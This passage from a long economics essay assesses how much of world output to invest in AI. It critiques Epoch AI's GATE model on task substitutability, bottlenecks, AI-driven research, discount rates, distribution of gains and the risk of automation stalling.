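4. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives T = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − f), which equals L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1).

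The factor 1/(1 − f) comes from people changing jobs and is the same for any ρ. The factor (1 − f)^(1/ρ) comes from the abundance of AI labor and approaches 1 as ρ becomes more negative. If people can't change jobs, this second factor is the only gain.

Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is 0.3, a 10 percent fall in the price of one task relative to another raises its relative use by only about 3 percent. The table shows the labor input as a multiple of what people would supply without automation.

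| ρ | σ | AI does 30% of tasks, people move | AI does 30%, people can't move | AI does 90%, people move | AI does 90%, people can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 0.61 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 350 | 35 |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 27 | 2.7 |
| −5 (the lowest GATE allows) | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 16 | 1.6 |

If AI becomes able to do another 8.5 percent of tasks each year, as in the earlier growth example, a lower ρ delays rapid growth by only a few years. At GATE's default ρ, output growth reaches 30 percent a year when AI can do 53 percent of tasks. At a ρ of −2.33, it reaches that rate when AI can do 74 percent, two and a half years later. If people also can't change jobs, it does so at 92 percent, about four and a half years later than at the default. At an interest rate of 5 percent, these delays reduce the value of the gain by 12 to 21 percent.

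The effect on the return to the next dollar invested is larger. When AI can do 30 percent of tasks, a little more training raises output by 44 percent less if ρ is −2.33, and by 83 percent less if people also can't change jobs. If GATE's investment share of 24 percent of world output fell in proportion, it would be about 13 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The share would probably fall by less than this, because the planner also invests to reach full automation, at which point ρ no longer matters.

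### Whether past data show how easily tasks replace each other

Epoch AI's default comes from a survey that found elasticities of substitution between capital and labor of 0.45 to 0.87 in whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such figures are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that are already automated and also switch some tasks from people to machines. This switching makes capital and labor look like better substitutes for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore set σ to 0.3, the lowest of the capital–labor estimates they cite.

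They also point to computers' share of income in US private business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks could easily replace each other, businesses would have shifted so far toward cheap computing that the share would have risen. The fall suggests σ is below 1 but doesn't show how far below. The data also mostly predate the AI buildout.

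All of these estimates describe economies in which machines took over tasks gradually. None of those economies had unlimited labor for a third of its tasks, and a formula that fits small changes may not fit a change that large.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) object to using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Washing a customer's hair and cutting it go together, while a podcast and its transcript can partly replace each other. Benzell says he wouldn't know how to start estimating the elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin adds that AI could take over every task in making one product long before it can do every task in the economy. Output of that product could then grow very quickly, but people would still want the things that AI can't make.

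The elasticity may also change as AI improves. In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub gives the example of AI that does routine work, making experienced professionals more productive. More capable AI might later supervise those professionals or replace them. Golub thinks a changing ρ could alter even the general pattern of GATE's results. If ρ started low and rose as AI improved, early gains would be smaller than in GATE and later ones larger, so the planner would spend less at first.

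Golub also asks what happens if automation creates new work for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. In a model where every task is essential, a new task that only people can do is another bottleneck. If such tasks kept appearing, full automation would never happen, and the total gain would be smaller.

### Weak links and slow growth

The argument that bottlenecks can hold back AI-driven growth goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. They showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do almost everything, and that bottlenecks in research can prevent explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how strong these bottlenecks, or "weak links", are.

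They start with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5. Automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 percent if σ is 0.3 and cognitive work accounts for half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP.

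GATE's formulas give a far larger gain when AI automates half of human work. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, with ordinary capital fixed throughout.

| Assumptions | Rise in output when AI does half of human work |
|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 214% |
| Same, but people can't change jobs | 100% |
| Same, and σ is 0.3 instead of 0.61 | 21% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 18% |

The 18 percent figure therefore depends heavily on assuming that displaced people add nothing to output elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining human work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the formula would give about 48 percent.

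Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as they have in US private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

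In the slow version, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not AI can eventually do everything. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar in 75 years is worth about 2 cents today, so a planner who believed this version would have little reason to spend on full automation now. But the model can't be used to find the best share, because it treats investment and research as fixed shares of output.

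The evidence for the slow version is also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If tasks moved to machines half as quickly as estimated, Jones and Tonetti's lower limit on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links, though people can accept the weak-links model and still expect rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead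 predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and argues that Jones's model would then produce rapid growth too. They therefore disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do the last tasks, which can't be settled with past data on σ.

If AI could never do 5 percent of tasks, the total gain would be finite. With σ at 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold if people stayed in their old jobs, but about 72-fold if everyone moved into the tasks AI couldn't do. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Permanent bottlenecks therefore make the gain much smaller only if people can't move into the bottleneck tasks.

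### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but don't expect the economy to do the same. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

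Part of their argument is that people who first ask how rich a country could plausibly be in 15 years will predict much lower growth than people who start with a growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles an economy in 15 years, and growth of 16.6 percent a year makes it ten times as large.

They also argue that double-digit growth requires several things to happen at once. AI has to automate work quickly throughout the economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on what it produces instead of on personal services or scarce land. Firms have to invest, buyers need enough money to buy the output, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. AI also has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively. Requiring all of these conditions may be too strict, since very fast progress on one could make up for a shortfall in another.

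By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. The two positions are partly compatible, because explosive growth can be possible but unlikely by 2040.

Even the 4 to 5 percent baseline would be worth a great deal. If US growth rose from 2 to 4.7 percent a year, GDP in 2041 would be about $65 trillion instead of $44 trillion in today's prices. At an interest rate of 5 percent, getting the extra $21 trillion a year one year sooner would be worth about $10 trillion today, or 31 percent of US GDP in 2026. Growth that is slow by the standards of AI forecasts could therefore still justify heavy investment. The stronger objection to investing heavily is that another data center does little to remove the obstacles Moll and Imas worry about, such as messy jobs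 and customers who want to deal with people.

### One formula, two very different estimates

Acemoglu's estimate of the gain is far smaller. In 2024, Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Bunel, used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital). The formula multiplies four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists side by side.

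| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because it multiplies four inputs that are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as high as his.

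At 5 percent interest, the world could spend at most about 1 percent of its output each year for the first ten years and still break even on Acemoglu's estimate, or about 10.5 percent on Aghion and Bunel's. These limits assume that the gain applies to the whole world, begins in year ten and lasts forever. On Acemoglu's estimate, actual spending of 0.75 percent therefore already looks close to the limit, even before counting the cost of replacing chips after year ten.

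AI can do much longer tasks now than in 2024, so Acemoglu's first two inputs are probably too low. The formula also leaves out new capital, faster research and new products. Korinek and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for the period up to 2030, with three sets of inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center, they get productivity gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years. The gains differ partly because Korinek and colleagues assume that firms use AI in 20, 40 or 60 percent of the cases where it could help.

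### Robots, adoption and scarce resources

GATE's digital workers need only computing power, but much of the world's work is physical. Epoch AI says in *GATE* that the difference between digital and physical work probably matters a lot, but that there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks.

Suppose half of GATE's 3.6 billion workers do physical work and one robot could replace each of them. At an invented price of $25,000 each, the robots would cost $45 trillion, a tenth of the value of the world's existing buildings and machinery. The economy could afford that over several years, but producing the robots would be harder. If factories made a million robots in the first year and doubled production every year, reaching 1.8 billion would take almost 11 years. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* raises the possibility that robots could help build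 other robots. That could make such doubling easier to sustain.

Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by around the end of the decade. Even if this is right, part of the gain has to wait until the robots are built. Building them also shifts spending away from AI as this field defines it, because robot bodies are neither computing hardware nor research. Total investment might therefore rise while the AI investment share fell.

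For similar reasons, Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of GATE's 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Growth that fast would require large gains even from people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. They also doubt that housing, politics and medical trials could change so quickly. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, the simulated economy still grew by 10 percent in 2030. A model that can't produce a slow transition under any settings can't show how little the world should spend if one occurs.

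Slow adoption weakens the case for buying hardware now more than the case for funding research. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a five-year delay before businesses use a new AI ability lowers the value of the gain by 22 percent. A better algorithm would still be useful after five years, but at GATE's rate of loss only 22 percent of today's chips would still be working. A planner who expected slow adoption would therefore continue to fund research but put off buying most of the chips for running AI. Since hardware is a large part of AI spending, the best share of output to invest in AI could be much lower today and higher later.

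The delay could sometimes be permanent. Understanding AI points out that machines already make excellent coffee, yet many customers still pay for a person to operate the machine. Such preferences reduce the total gain from automation, though people could spend more on personal services as they get richer, which would keep those workers economically productive.

Scarce resources such as land can also reduce the gain from automation, but GATE gives them no weight by default. With a weight of 0.1, doubling both the labor input and ordinary capital would raise output by 87 percent instead of 100, so growth would slow even after full automation. Benzell and Fradkin suggest treating such resources as a stronger bottleneck, since more computing can't create more beachfront land. This would reduce the best share of output to invest in AI mainly in later years, because land hardly limits the first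 trillion dollars of AI spending.

### When AI does the research

Other critics think GATE underestimates AI. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review for Epoch AI, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls some of the model's assumptions fatal because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections. He asked how the model handles AI that becomes a better researcher as it gets more training, or that speeds up the construction of chip factories. Even the 95th percentile scenario on the website was much less aggressive than his median forecast.

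Greenblatt is right that the equations leave these effects out. Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate proportional to S^(−φ) × R^λ, where φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how strongly research spending, R, affects growth. If AI systems did the research, better software would let the same chips run more of them. R would then rise in proportion to S, and the growth rate would be proportional to S^(λ − φ). Progress would speed up if λ were greater than φ and slow down if λ were smaller, until software approached its technical limit.

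The next table shows how long software would take to become 100 times as efficient. It uses the technical paper's φ of 0.32, initial progress of 70 percent a year and an efficiency limit of 10,000 times the starting level.

| Who does the research | λ | Years |
|---|---|---|
| People, with a constant budget | 0.14 | 23 |
| AI systems that can't divide the work well | 0.14 | 15 |
| AI systems that divide it as well as human programmers | 0.4 | 7.5 |

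The 0.4 is the Stockfish estimate before Epoch AI reduced it to account for higher pay. That reduction doesn't apply when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Trammell argues that large numbers of researchers can't easily divide up their work, which is still a reason to use a lower value. A reply in the discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) is that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly, so they may duplicate less work than people do. Nobody has measured λ for millions of AI researchers, and the difference between 7.5 and 15 years depends on it.

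AIs doing research would also need computing for their experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* very roughly estimates that AI labs use 60 percent of their computing to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and only 10 percent for experiments. Running millions of AI researchers on the same chips would leave less computing for testing their ideas. The article also quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing would make work on Gemini perhaps five times faster. In GATE, ten times the research budget makes progress only 38 percent faster. The researcher's guess was casual, but if it is anywhere near right, the next dollar spent on computing for research would bring a far higher return than GATE assumes.

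Outside computer science, experiments often involve laboratories and patients as well as chips. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports scenarios in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research and output rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only doubles in some other fields.

These other fields matter because GATE has no technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that this could make the results too conservative, but including such progress would often lead to infinite consumption, which the model can't easily handle. If AI spending produced better medicines, materials and machines, the total gain would be larger and the best share of output to invest would be higher. Progress that would happen regardless of AI spending slightly lowers the best share. It makes AI's output more valuable but also makes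 future people richer, so each extra dollar matters less to them. With GATE's curvature of utility, 1 percent of such progress a year reduces the value of a gain 20 years away by about 9 percent.

Faster research by AI also raises the return on spending before AI takes over the research. Under the assumptions in the table, making today's software 10 percent more efficient brings the hundredfold improvement forward by about seven weeks in all three cases. But at an interest rate of 5 percent, gaining those seven weeks is worth more than twice as much when the improvement is 7.5 years away as when it is 23 years away. Once AI systems do the research, more spending on human researchers matters little, and the best share of output to invest depends mostly on how many chips the AI researchers can use productively.

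## Discounting and the willingness to postpone consumption

Two planners who agree about everything AI will do can still choose very different investment shares if one is more willing to postpone consumption. Expected growth affects saving in two opposite ways. A fast-growing economy offers high returns, which encourage saving (the substitution effect). But people who expect to be rich later have less reason to go without now (the wealth effect). Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the future wealth depends on today's saving.

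### Why the source of the gains matters

Suppose a household is not impatient, and each unit it saves becomes 4 units in ten years. The curvature of its utility, η, is 1.45, the value used in GATE. If it consumes c₁ now and c₂ in ten years, an extra unit consumed now is worth c₁^(−η), while the 4 units it could become are worth 4 × c₂^(−η). The two are equal when c₂ is 4^(1/η) ≈ 2.6 times c₁.

If the household has no other income later, it reaches that ratio by saving 39 units, consuming 61 now and 158 in ten years. If it will receive 400 units in ten years anyway, it wants to borrow 21 units now, even though the return on saving is the same. The household ends up much richer in both cases, but only the first case requires it to save.

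The wealth effect also appears in the first case. If each unit saved became 8 units instead of 4, the household would save 34 units instead of 39. If η were 1, it would save 50 units whatever the return, and if η were below 1, it would save more as the return rose.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a whole economy in which the gains from AI don't depend on how much people save. Households believe that transformative AI could come in any year, with probabilities based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. When it comes, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. In the version where every household keeps its share of labor income, saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, meaning that people consume more than the economy produces and run down its capital. They do this even though they are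 patient, with a time discount rate of about 1 percent and η at 1.

GATE is closer to the case in which saving brings the gains, because its planner has to pay for the chips and research that make automation possible. The real world lies somewhere between that case and the one in which the gains arrive regardless of saving. If extra spending hardly changes the date of full automation (a low elasticity of speed to spending), the case for investment is weaker, both because each dollar earns little and because people have reason to consume more now if they will be rich anyway.

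### The best saving rate after full automation

Once machines can do all work, every input to production can be accumulated, apart from things like land. Output is then proportional to capital: Y = A × K, where K now includes machine workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches this form of production at full automation, and *GATE* describes its own economy as gradually converging to it. It allows a simple derivation of the best saving rate:

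1. If the economy invests a share s of its output and capital wears out at rate δ, capital grows at sA − δ. Output and consumption grow at the same rate, g.
2. Another unit of capital produces A and loses δ, so the net return is A − δ. It doesn't fall as capital accumulates.
3. The Ramsey rule sets this return equal to β + η × g, where β is the time discount rate. The best growth rate is therefore g = (A − δ − β)/η.
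4. Growing at that rate takes a saving share of (g + δ)/A, which gives

s = (A − δ − β + ηδ) / (ηA).

As A becomes very large, s approaches 1/η. The table uses GATE's values of 6.5 percent for δ and 5 percent for β, sets A to an illustrative 0.4, and assumes no population growth.

| η | Best saving rate | Growth per year | Saving rate as A becomes very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28.5% | 100% |
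| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 65% | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 6 (the highest GATE allows) | 28% | 5% | 17% |

The world saves about 27 percent of its output, according to the World Bank figure that Epoch AI uses. A planner with η = 6 would save only slightly more than that, even after full automation.

Some growth models fix the saving rate instead of deriving it. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu use such a model to show that growth can exceed 30 percent a year if an AI system that replaces a worker is cheap enough. In the simple economy above, growth that fast requires an A of at least 1.35 if the saving rate is fixed at 27 percent. A planner with GATE's β and η would save two-thirds of output, so an A of 0.55 would be enough.

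These rates are for total saving after full automation. They are a poor guide to the best AI investment share today, when people still do most tasks and the return on extra capital falls as it accumulates. They also include investment in buildings and ordinary machinery. With A at 0.53, as in the machine-worker economy of the first section, GATE's values of δ, β and η give a saving rate of 66 percent. Two-thirds of the capital in that economy consists of machine workers, so about 44 percent of output would be invested in them.

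The formula is also sensitive to how quickly capital wears out. If two-thirds of the capital were computing hardware that wears out at 30 percent a year, the rate used in GATE, capital as a whole would wear out at about 22 percent a year. With η at 1.45, the best saving rate would rise from 65 to 77 percent, but growth would fall from 20 to 9 percent because most of the saving would only replace old chips.

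### How growth changes the value of a future gain

Under the Ramsey rule, the discount rate for future dollars depends on growth. The table shows that rate and the present value of $1 trillion received in ten years, using the preferences in GATE (β = 5 percent, η = 1.45) and in DICE-AI (β = 1.1 percent, η = 1.35).

| Growth of consumption per person | Rate in GATE | Today's value | Rate in DICE-AI | Today's value |
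|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $610 billion | 1.1% | $900 billion |
| 3% | 9.35% | $390 billion | 5.15% | $600 billion |
| 20% | 34% | $33 billion | 28.1% | $60 billion |

At ordinary growth rates β matters a good deal. At 20 percent growth most of the discounting comes from η.

The earlier estimate that bringing full automation forward from year 10 to year 9 is worth $30 trillion used a fixed discount rate of 5 percent. With GATE's preferences, that rate is right only if consumption per person stays flat for the ten years, as it roughly would in GATE without AI. The estimate would fall to $20 trillion if consumption grew by 3 percent a year, and to $1.7 trillion if it grew by 20 percent a year.

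But the 34 percent rate is misleading for a different reason. It gives the value of a small additional gain to people who are already growing rich, whereas full automation would be what made them rich. Suppose consumption stays at c until automation in year T and then jumps to m times c. Bringing automation forward by a year replaces one year at c with one at m × c. Measured in today's dollars, this is worth

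c × e^(−βT) × (1 − m^(1−η)) / (η − 1).

If consumption rises tenfold in year 10, bringing the increase forward by one year is worth 0.87 times a year's present consumption under GATE's preferences. Discounting the extra consumption at 5 percent and ignoring η would give 5.5 times. Valuing every extra dollar as if it went to someone already ten times as rich would give only 0.19 times, which is too low because the first dollars of the gain go to people who are still poor, so those dollars are worth far more than the last ones.

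The next table shows the largest share of one year's consumption that people would give up to bring the tenfold rise forward by a year, given that each further cut hurts more than the one before.

| β | η = 1, ten years away | η = 1.45, ten years away | η = 3, ten years away | η = 1.45, thirty years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 67% | 29% | 67% |
| 3% | 82% | 58% | 24% | 40% |
| 5% | 75% | 52% | 21% | 26% |
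| 7% | 68% | 46% | 18% | 16% |

These are upper limits, like the earlier figure from Sevilla and colleagues. When automation is ten years away, η matters much more than where β falls within GATE's range of 3 to 7 percent, but β also matters a great deal when automation is thirty years away.

This helps explain why GATE's planner invests so much, even though it requires a dollar invested today to return $46 if the payoff comes in ten years, after consumption has risen tenfold. Much of the early spending pays off sooner, while people are still relatively poor. In the earlier example, the first $1 trillion moved into software research raises output by $6 trillion a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. If that takes three years and consumption rises 1.8-fold in the meantime, one year of that gain is worth $2.2 trillion today.

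### GATE's time discount rate

Epoch AI based its β of 5 percent on two publications about public projects. Moore, Boardman and colleagues (2004), in *"Just give me a number!" Practical values for the social discount rate*, recommend discounting a project's costs and benefits at 3.5 percent a year if it lasts less than 50 years and doesn't displace private investment. Epoch AI also cites the observation that developed countries tend to use rates of 3 to 7 percent, from *Theory and Practice in the Choice of Social Discount Rate*, a survey by Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2007) for the Asian Development Bank.

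Those rates discount consumption, measured in dollars. In the Ramsey rule they correspond to r, which already includes an allowance for people getting richer. GATE instead uses 5 percent to discount utility, and its equations then add η × g, so the model counts the effect of growth twice. Its list of parameters also mixes up the two kinds of discounting, calling β the "consumption discount rate" but explaining it with an example about utility.

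Subtracting η × g from the published rates corrects this. If those rates are based on consumption per person growing by 2 percent a year, and η is 1.45, a consumption discount rate of 5 percent corresponds to a β of 2.1 percent, and a rate of 3.5 percent to a β of 0.6 percent. GATE's planner is therefore more impatient than GATE's own sources imply, and correcting this alone should raise the best investment share.

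With β at 2.1 percent, the saving rate after full automation rises from 65 to 70 percent. The maximum share of a year's consumption that people would give up to bring automation forward by one year rises from 52 to 61 percent if automation is ten years away, and from 26 to 48 percent if it is thirty years away. The error therefore matters most to someone who expects slow progress.

With growth of 2 percent, GATE's preferences imply a required return of 7.9 percent. Nearly all governments require less. Moore and Vining, in *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate*, put most rich countries' rates between 3 and 5.5 percent. Some economists recommend 6 to 8 percent because they think public projects should earn as much as the private investments they displace. Moore, Boardman and Vining (2013), in *More appropriate discounting*, reject that method. They would base the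 discount rate on how people trade off present and future consumption, and account separately for any private investment a project displaces.

Moore and Vining also find that more governments now apply lower discount rates to more distant years. An economy heading for full automation would call for rates that rise for a while, because faster growth justifies a higher rate.

### Evidence on η

In the standard model, 1/η is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. Economists usually estimate it from how consumption growth varies with expected returns. If the elasticity is 0.5 (η = 2), consumption grows half a percentage point faster when the expected return is one point higher.

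GATE bases its value of η on *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013), a review of 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 studies. The average for the United States is 0.594, and η is the inverse of this elasticity, so it would be about 1.7. Epoch AI lowered η to 1.45 (or 1.5 in another part of the technical paper), partly because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption and GATE's economy becomes very rich.

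Epoch AI misread the size of that income effect as 0.13 for each doubling of income. The review measures income in logarithms, so one doubling raises the US elasticity by only 0.134 × ln 2 = 0.09, to 0.687. This lowers η to 1.46, which the default happens to fit. The effect is weak. It shrinks from 0.134 to 0.080 when Havranek and colleagues account for how many households own stocks, and the uncertainty is then larger than the estimate.

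US households are also an odd choice for a model of the world economy. The average estimate over all countries is 0.5, which gives an η of 2 and lowers the saving rate after full automation from 65 to 52 percent. Giving each study equal weight raises the average to 0.7, close to GATE's value. Among the countries with the most estimates, averages range from 0.1 in Sweden to 0.9 in Japan.

A more serious problem is that researchers tend not to publish estimates that are negative or statistically insignificant. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) finds that this raises the average estimate by about 0.5. The corrected average is zero for studies that use data on whole economies. Taken literally, this would make η infinite. Nobody would postpone any consumption for a higher return, and an economy with an A of 0.4 would save only 16 percent of its output, enough to replace worn-out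 capital.

That conclusion is too strong. The studies measure how people respond to ordinary changes in returns, and people who can't borrow or don't follow financial markets may hardly respond even if they would wait for a large enough reward. None of the data covers returns of 30 percent a year across a whole economy. Still, the correction suggests that η is more likely to be above 1.45 than below it, and a higher η would lower the best investment share.

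Evidence on risk aversion suggests a lower η. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) examines 1,021 estimates that separate risk aversion from unwillingness to postpone consumption, and finds that published estimates of risk aversion are too high. The standard model can't combine low risk aversion with a strong unwillingness to postpone consumption, because η represents both. *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges the same limitation in its own model.

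### The ethical dispute over β

Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper set β at zero. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. This method has therefore produced very large investment shares from the beginning, even without AI.

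The main difficulty with a β of zero is that it can imply postponing consumption forever. In the economy where output is A × K, the best saving rate is 100 percent when β is zero and η is 1, because saving a bit more is always worthwhile. In the 1960s the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued for examining what a discount rate implies before adopting it on principle. Raising η also avoids the problem. With η at 1.45 and β still at zero, the best saving rate is 74 percent.

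Climate economics revived the dispute. The *Stern Review* of 2006 treated all generations equally and discounted utility by only 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction. William Nordhaus, who created DICE, objected that β and η should together match the returns people actually demand on their investments. Otherwise a government could move money from high-return projects to low-return ones. Kenneth Arrow defended some discounting on moral grounds, arguing that people are entitled to give more weight to themselves and those close to them than to distant strangers.

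Experts still disagree about the discount rate. *Discounting Disentangled* (2015), by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, surveys more than 200 of them and finds that more than three-quarters would accept a consumption discount rate of 2 percent for long-term public projects. Only a minority of the answers fit the simple Ramsey rule. In an earlier version of the paper, the recommended rates average 2.27 percent and range from 0 to 10 percent. At 2 percent growth, DICE-AI's preferences imply a rate of 3.8 percent, so even its planner discounts future consumption more heavily than the average expert recommends.

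For AI, the dispute matters less the sooner full automation is expected. Most people who would pay for AI investment over the next ten years would live to see the result. β would then mainly reflect their own impatience and their chance of dying first, which raises fewer ethical problems than discounting the welfare of people not yet born. In the table above, lowering β from 5 percent to zero raises the largest acceptable sacrifice from 52 to 67 percent when automation is ten years away, and from 26 to 67 percent when it is thirty years away.

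### Households that would not share the gains

All these calculations assume that the people who give up consumption also receive the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that, without redistribution, a small group such as the owners of AI labs and data centers would probably receive most of the gains.

A planner who cares about individuals should value gains less when they go to people who already consume more. With η at 1.45, a dollar for someone who consumes ten times as much as the average person adds as much welfare as about 3.5 cents for the average person. If most of the money went to such people, the best investment share would be much lower than in a model with one representative household.

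In the first section's example economy, adding ten machine workers for every person raised output almost fivefold but cut wages by 55 percent. If the government taxed wage earners to pay for those machines and gave them nothing in return, they would lose both the tax and part of their wages. They would therefore choose to spend nothing on the machines, however patient they are and however large the total gain.

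Fear of being left out is, however, a strong reason for private saving, at least for households that have something to spare and can turn each unit saved into 4. The household that has 100 units now wanted to borrow 21 when it expected an income of 400 in ten years, but it saves 33 if it expects its wages to drop to 45 instead.

In another version of Maresca's model, AI takes over all labor, and each household's share of the income from AI labor is proportional to its wealth when AI arrives. Saving then starts at around 80 percent of output instead of being negative.

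But the saving doesn't make AI arrive sooner or increase the amount of AI labor, which Maresca holds fixed. Since all households start out identical and save equally, none gains a larger share, and all consume less than they could have. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and suggests that realistic obstacles, such as limits on borrowing, would reduce them. The 80 percent rate results from households competing for shares, so it isn't evidence that society should save that much.

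A believable promise to share the gains would therefore reduce private saving but increase support for AI investment. Households would feel less need to build up their own wealth, and they would have a reason to accept lower consumption now if that brought full automation closer.

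## Uncertain returns and the risk of catastrophe

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI will eventually do all human work and cause no lasting damage, but either assumption could be wrong. If automation stalls, the world loses at most what it invested, and the chance of a stall lowers the best investment share roughly in proportion. The loss from a catastrophe could be far greater, and investing less might make one less likely. The risk of catastrophe can lower the best share to zero, although some models imply that faster growth reduces that risk.

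### If automation stalls

In an earlier example, a planner spent a fixed amount each year until full automation arrived and then received $50 trillion a year. Suppose now that automation may stall permanently and add nothing to output, and that the planner finds out only on the date when full automation was due. The planner spends the same amount whether or not automation succeeds, but a lower chance of success reduces the expected gain. The table shows the best yearly spending as a share of 2026 world output.

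| Elasticity of speed to spending | Certain success | Even chance | One chance in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Halving the chance of success lowers optimal spending by slightly more than half. The chance of success would have to be around 5 percent to bring GATE's recommended investment down from 24 percent of output to the actual 0.75 percent. GATE's own extension for uncertainty, which assumes a much milder bad outcome, lowers the share only to about 15 percent.

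The example counts every dollar equally, so it leaves out risk aversion. To show the effect of risk aversion, the next table compares a certain 5.5-fold rise in consumption with an even chance of a tenfold rise or no rise, which gives the same consumption on average. The table lists the largest share of one year's consumption that people would give up to bring each prospect forward from year 10 to year 9, with a time discount rate of 5 percent.

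| Curvature of utility (η) | Certain 5.5-fold rise | Even chance of a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 50% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 46% | 33% |
| 3 | 21% | 12% |

At GATE's η, the uncertainty lowers the acceptable sacrifice by about 30 percent, and by more if η is higher. AI investment is also poor insurance, since it pays off when people are already getting rich. Roads and power lines would still be useful if automation stalled, so a cautious planner would put more money into them.

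### When to wait and when to find out

Suppose a $10 trillion AI program has an even chance of producing benefits worth $30 trillion and otherwise produces nothing. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 trillion on average. If new evidence will settle the question next year even without the program, the planner can wait and spend the money only if the news is good. At an interest rate of 5 percent, waiting is worth 0.5 × (30 − 10)/1.05 = $9.5 trillion on average.

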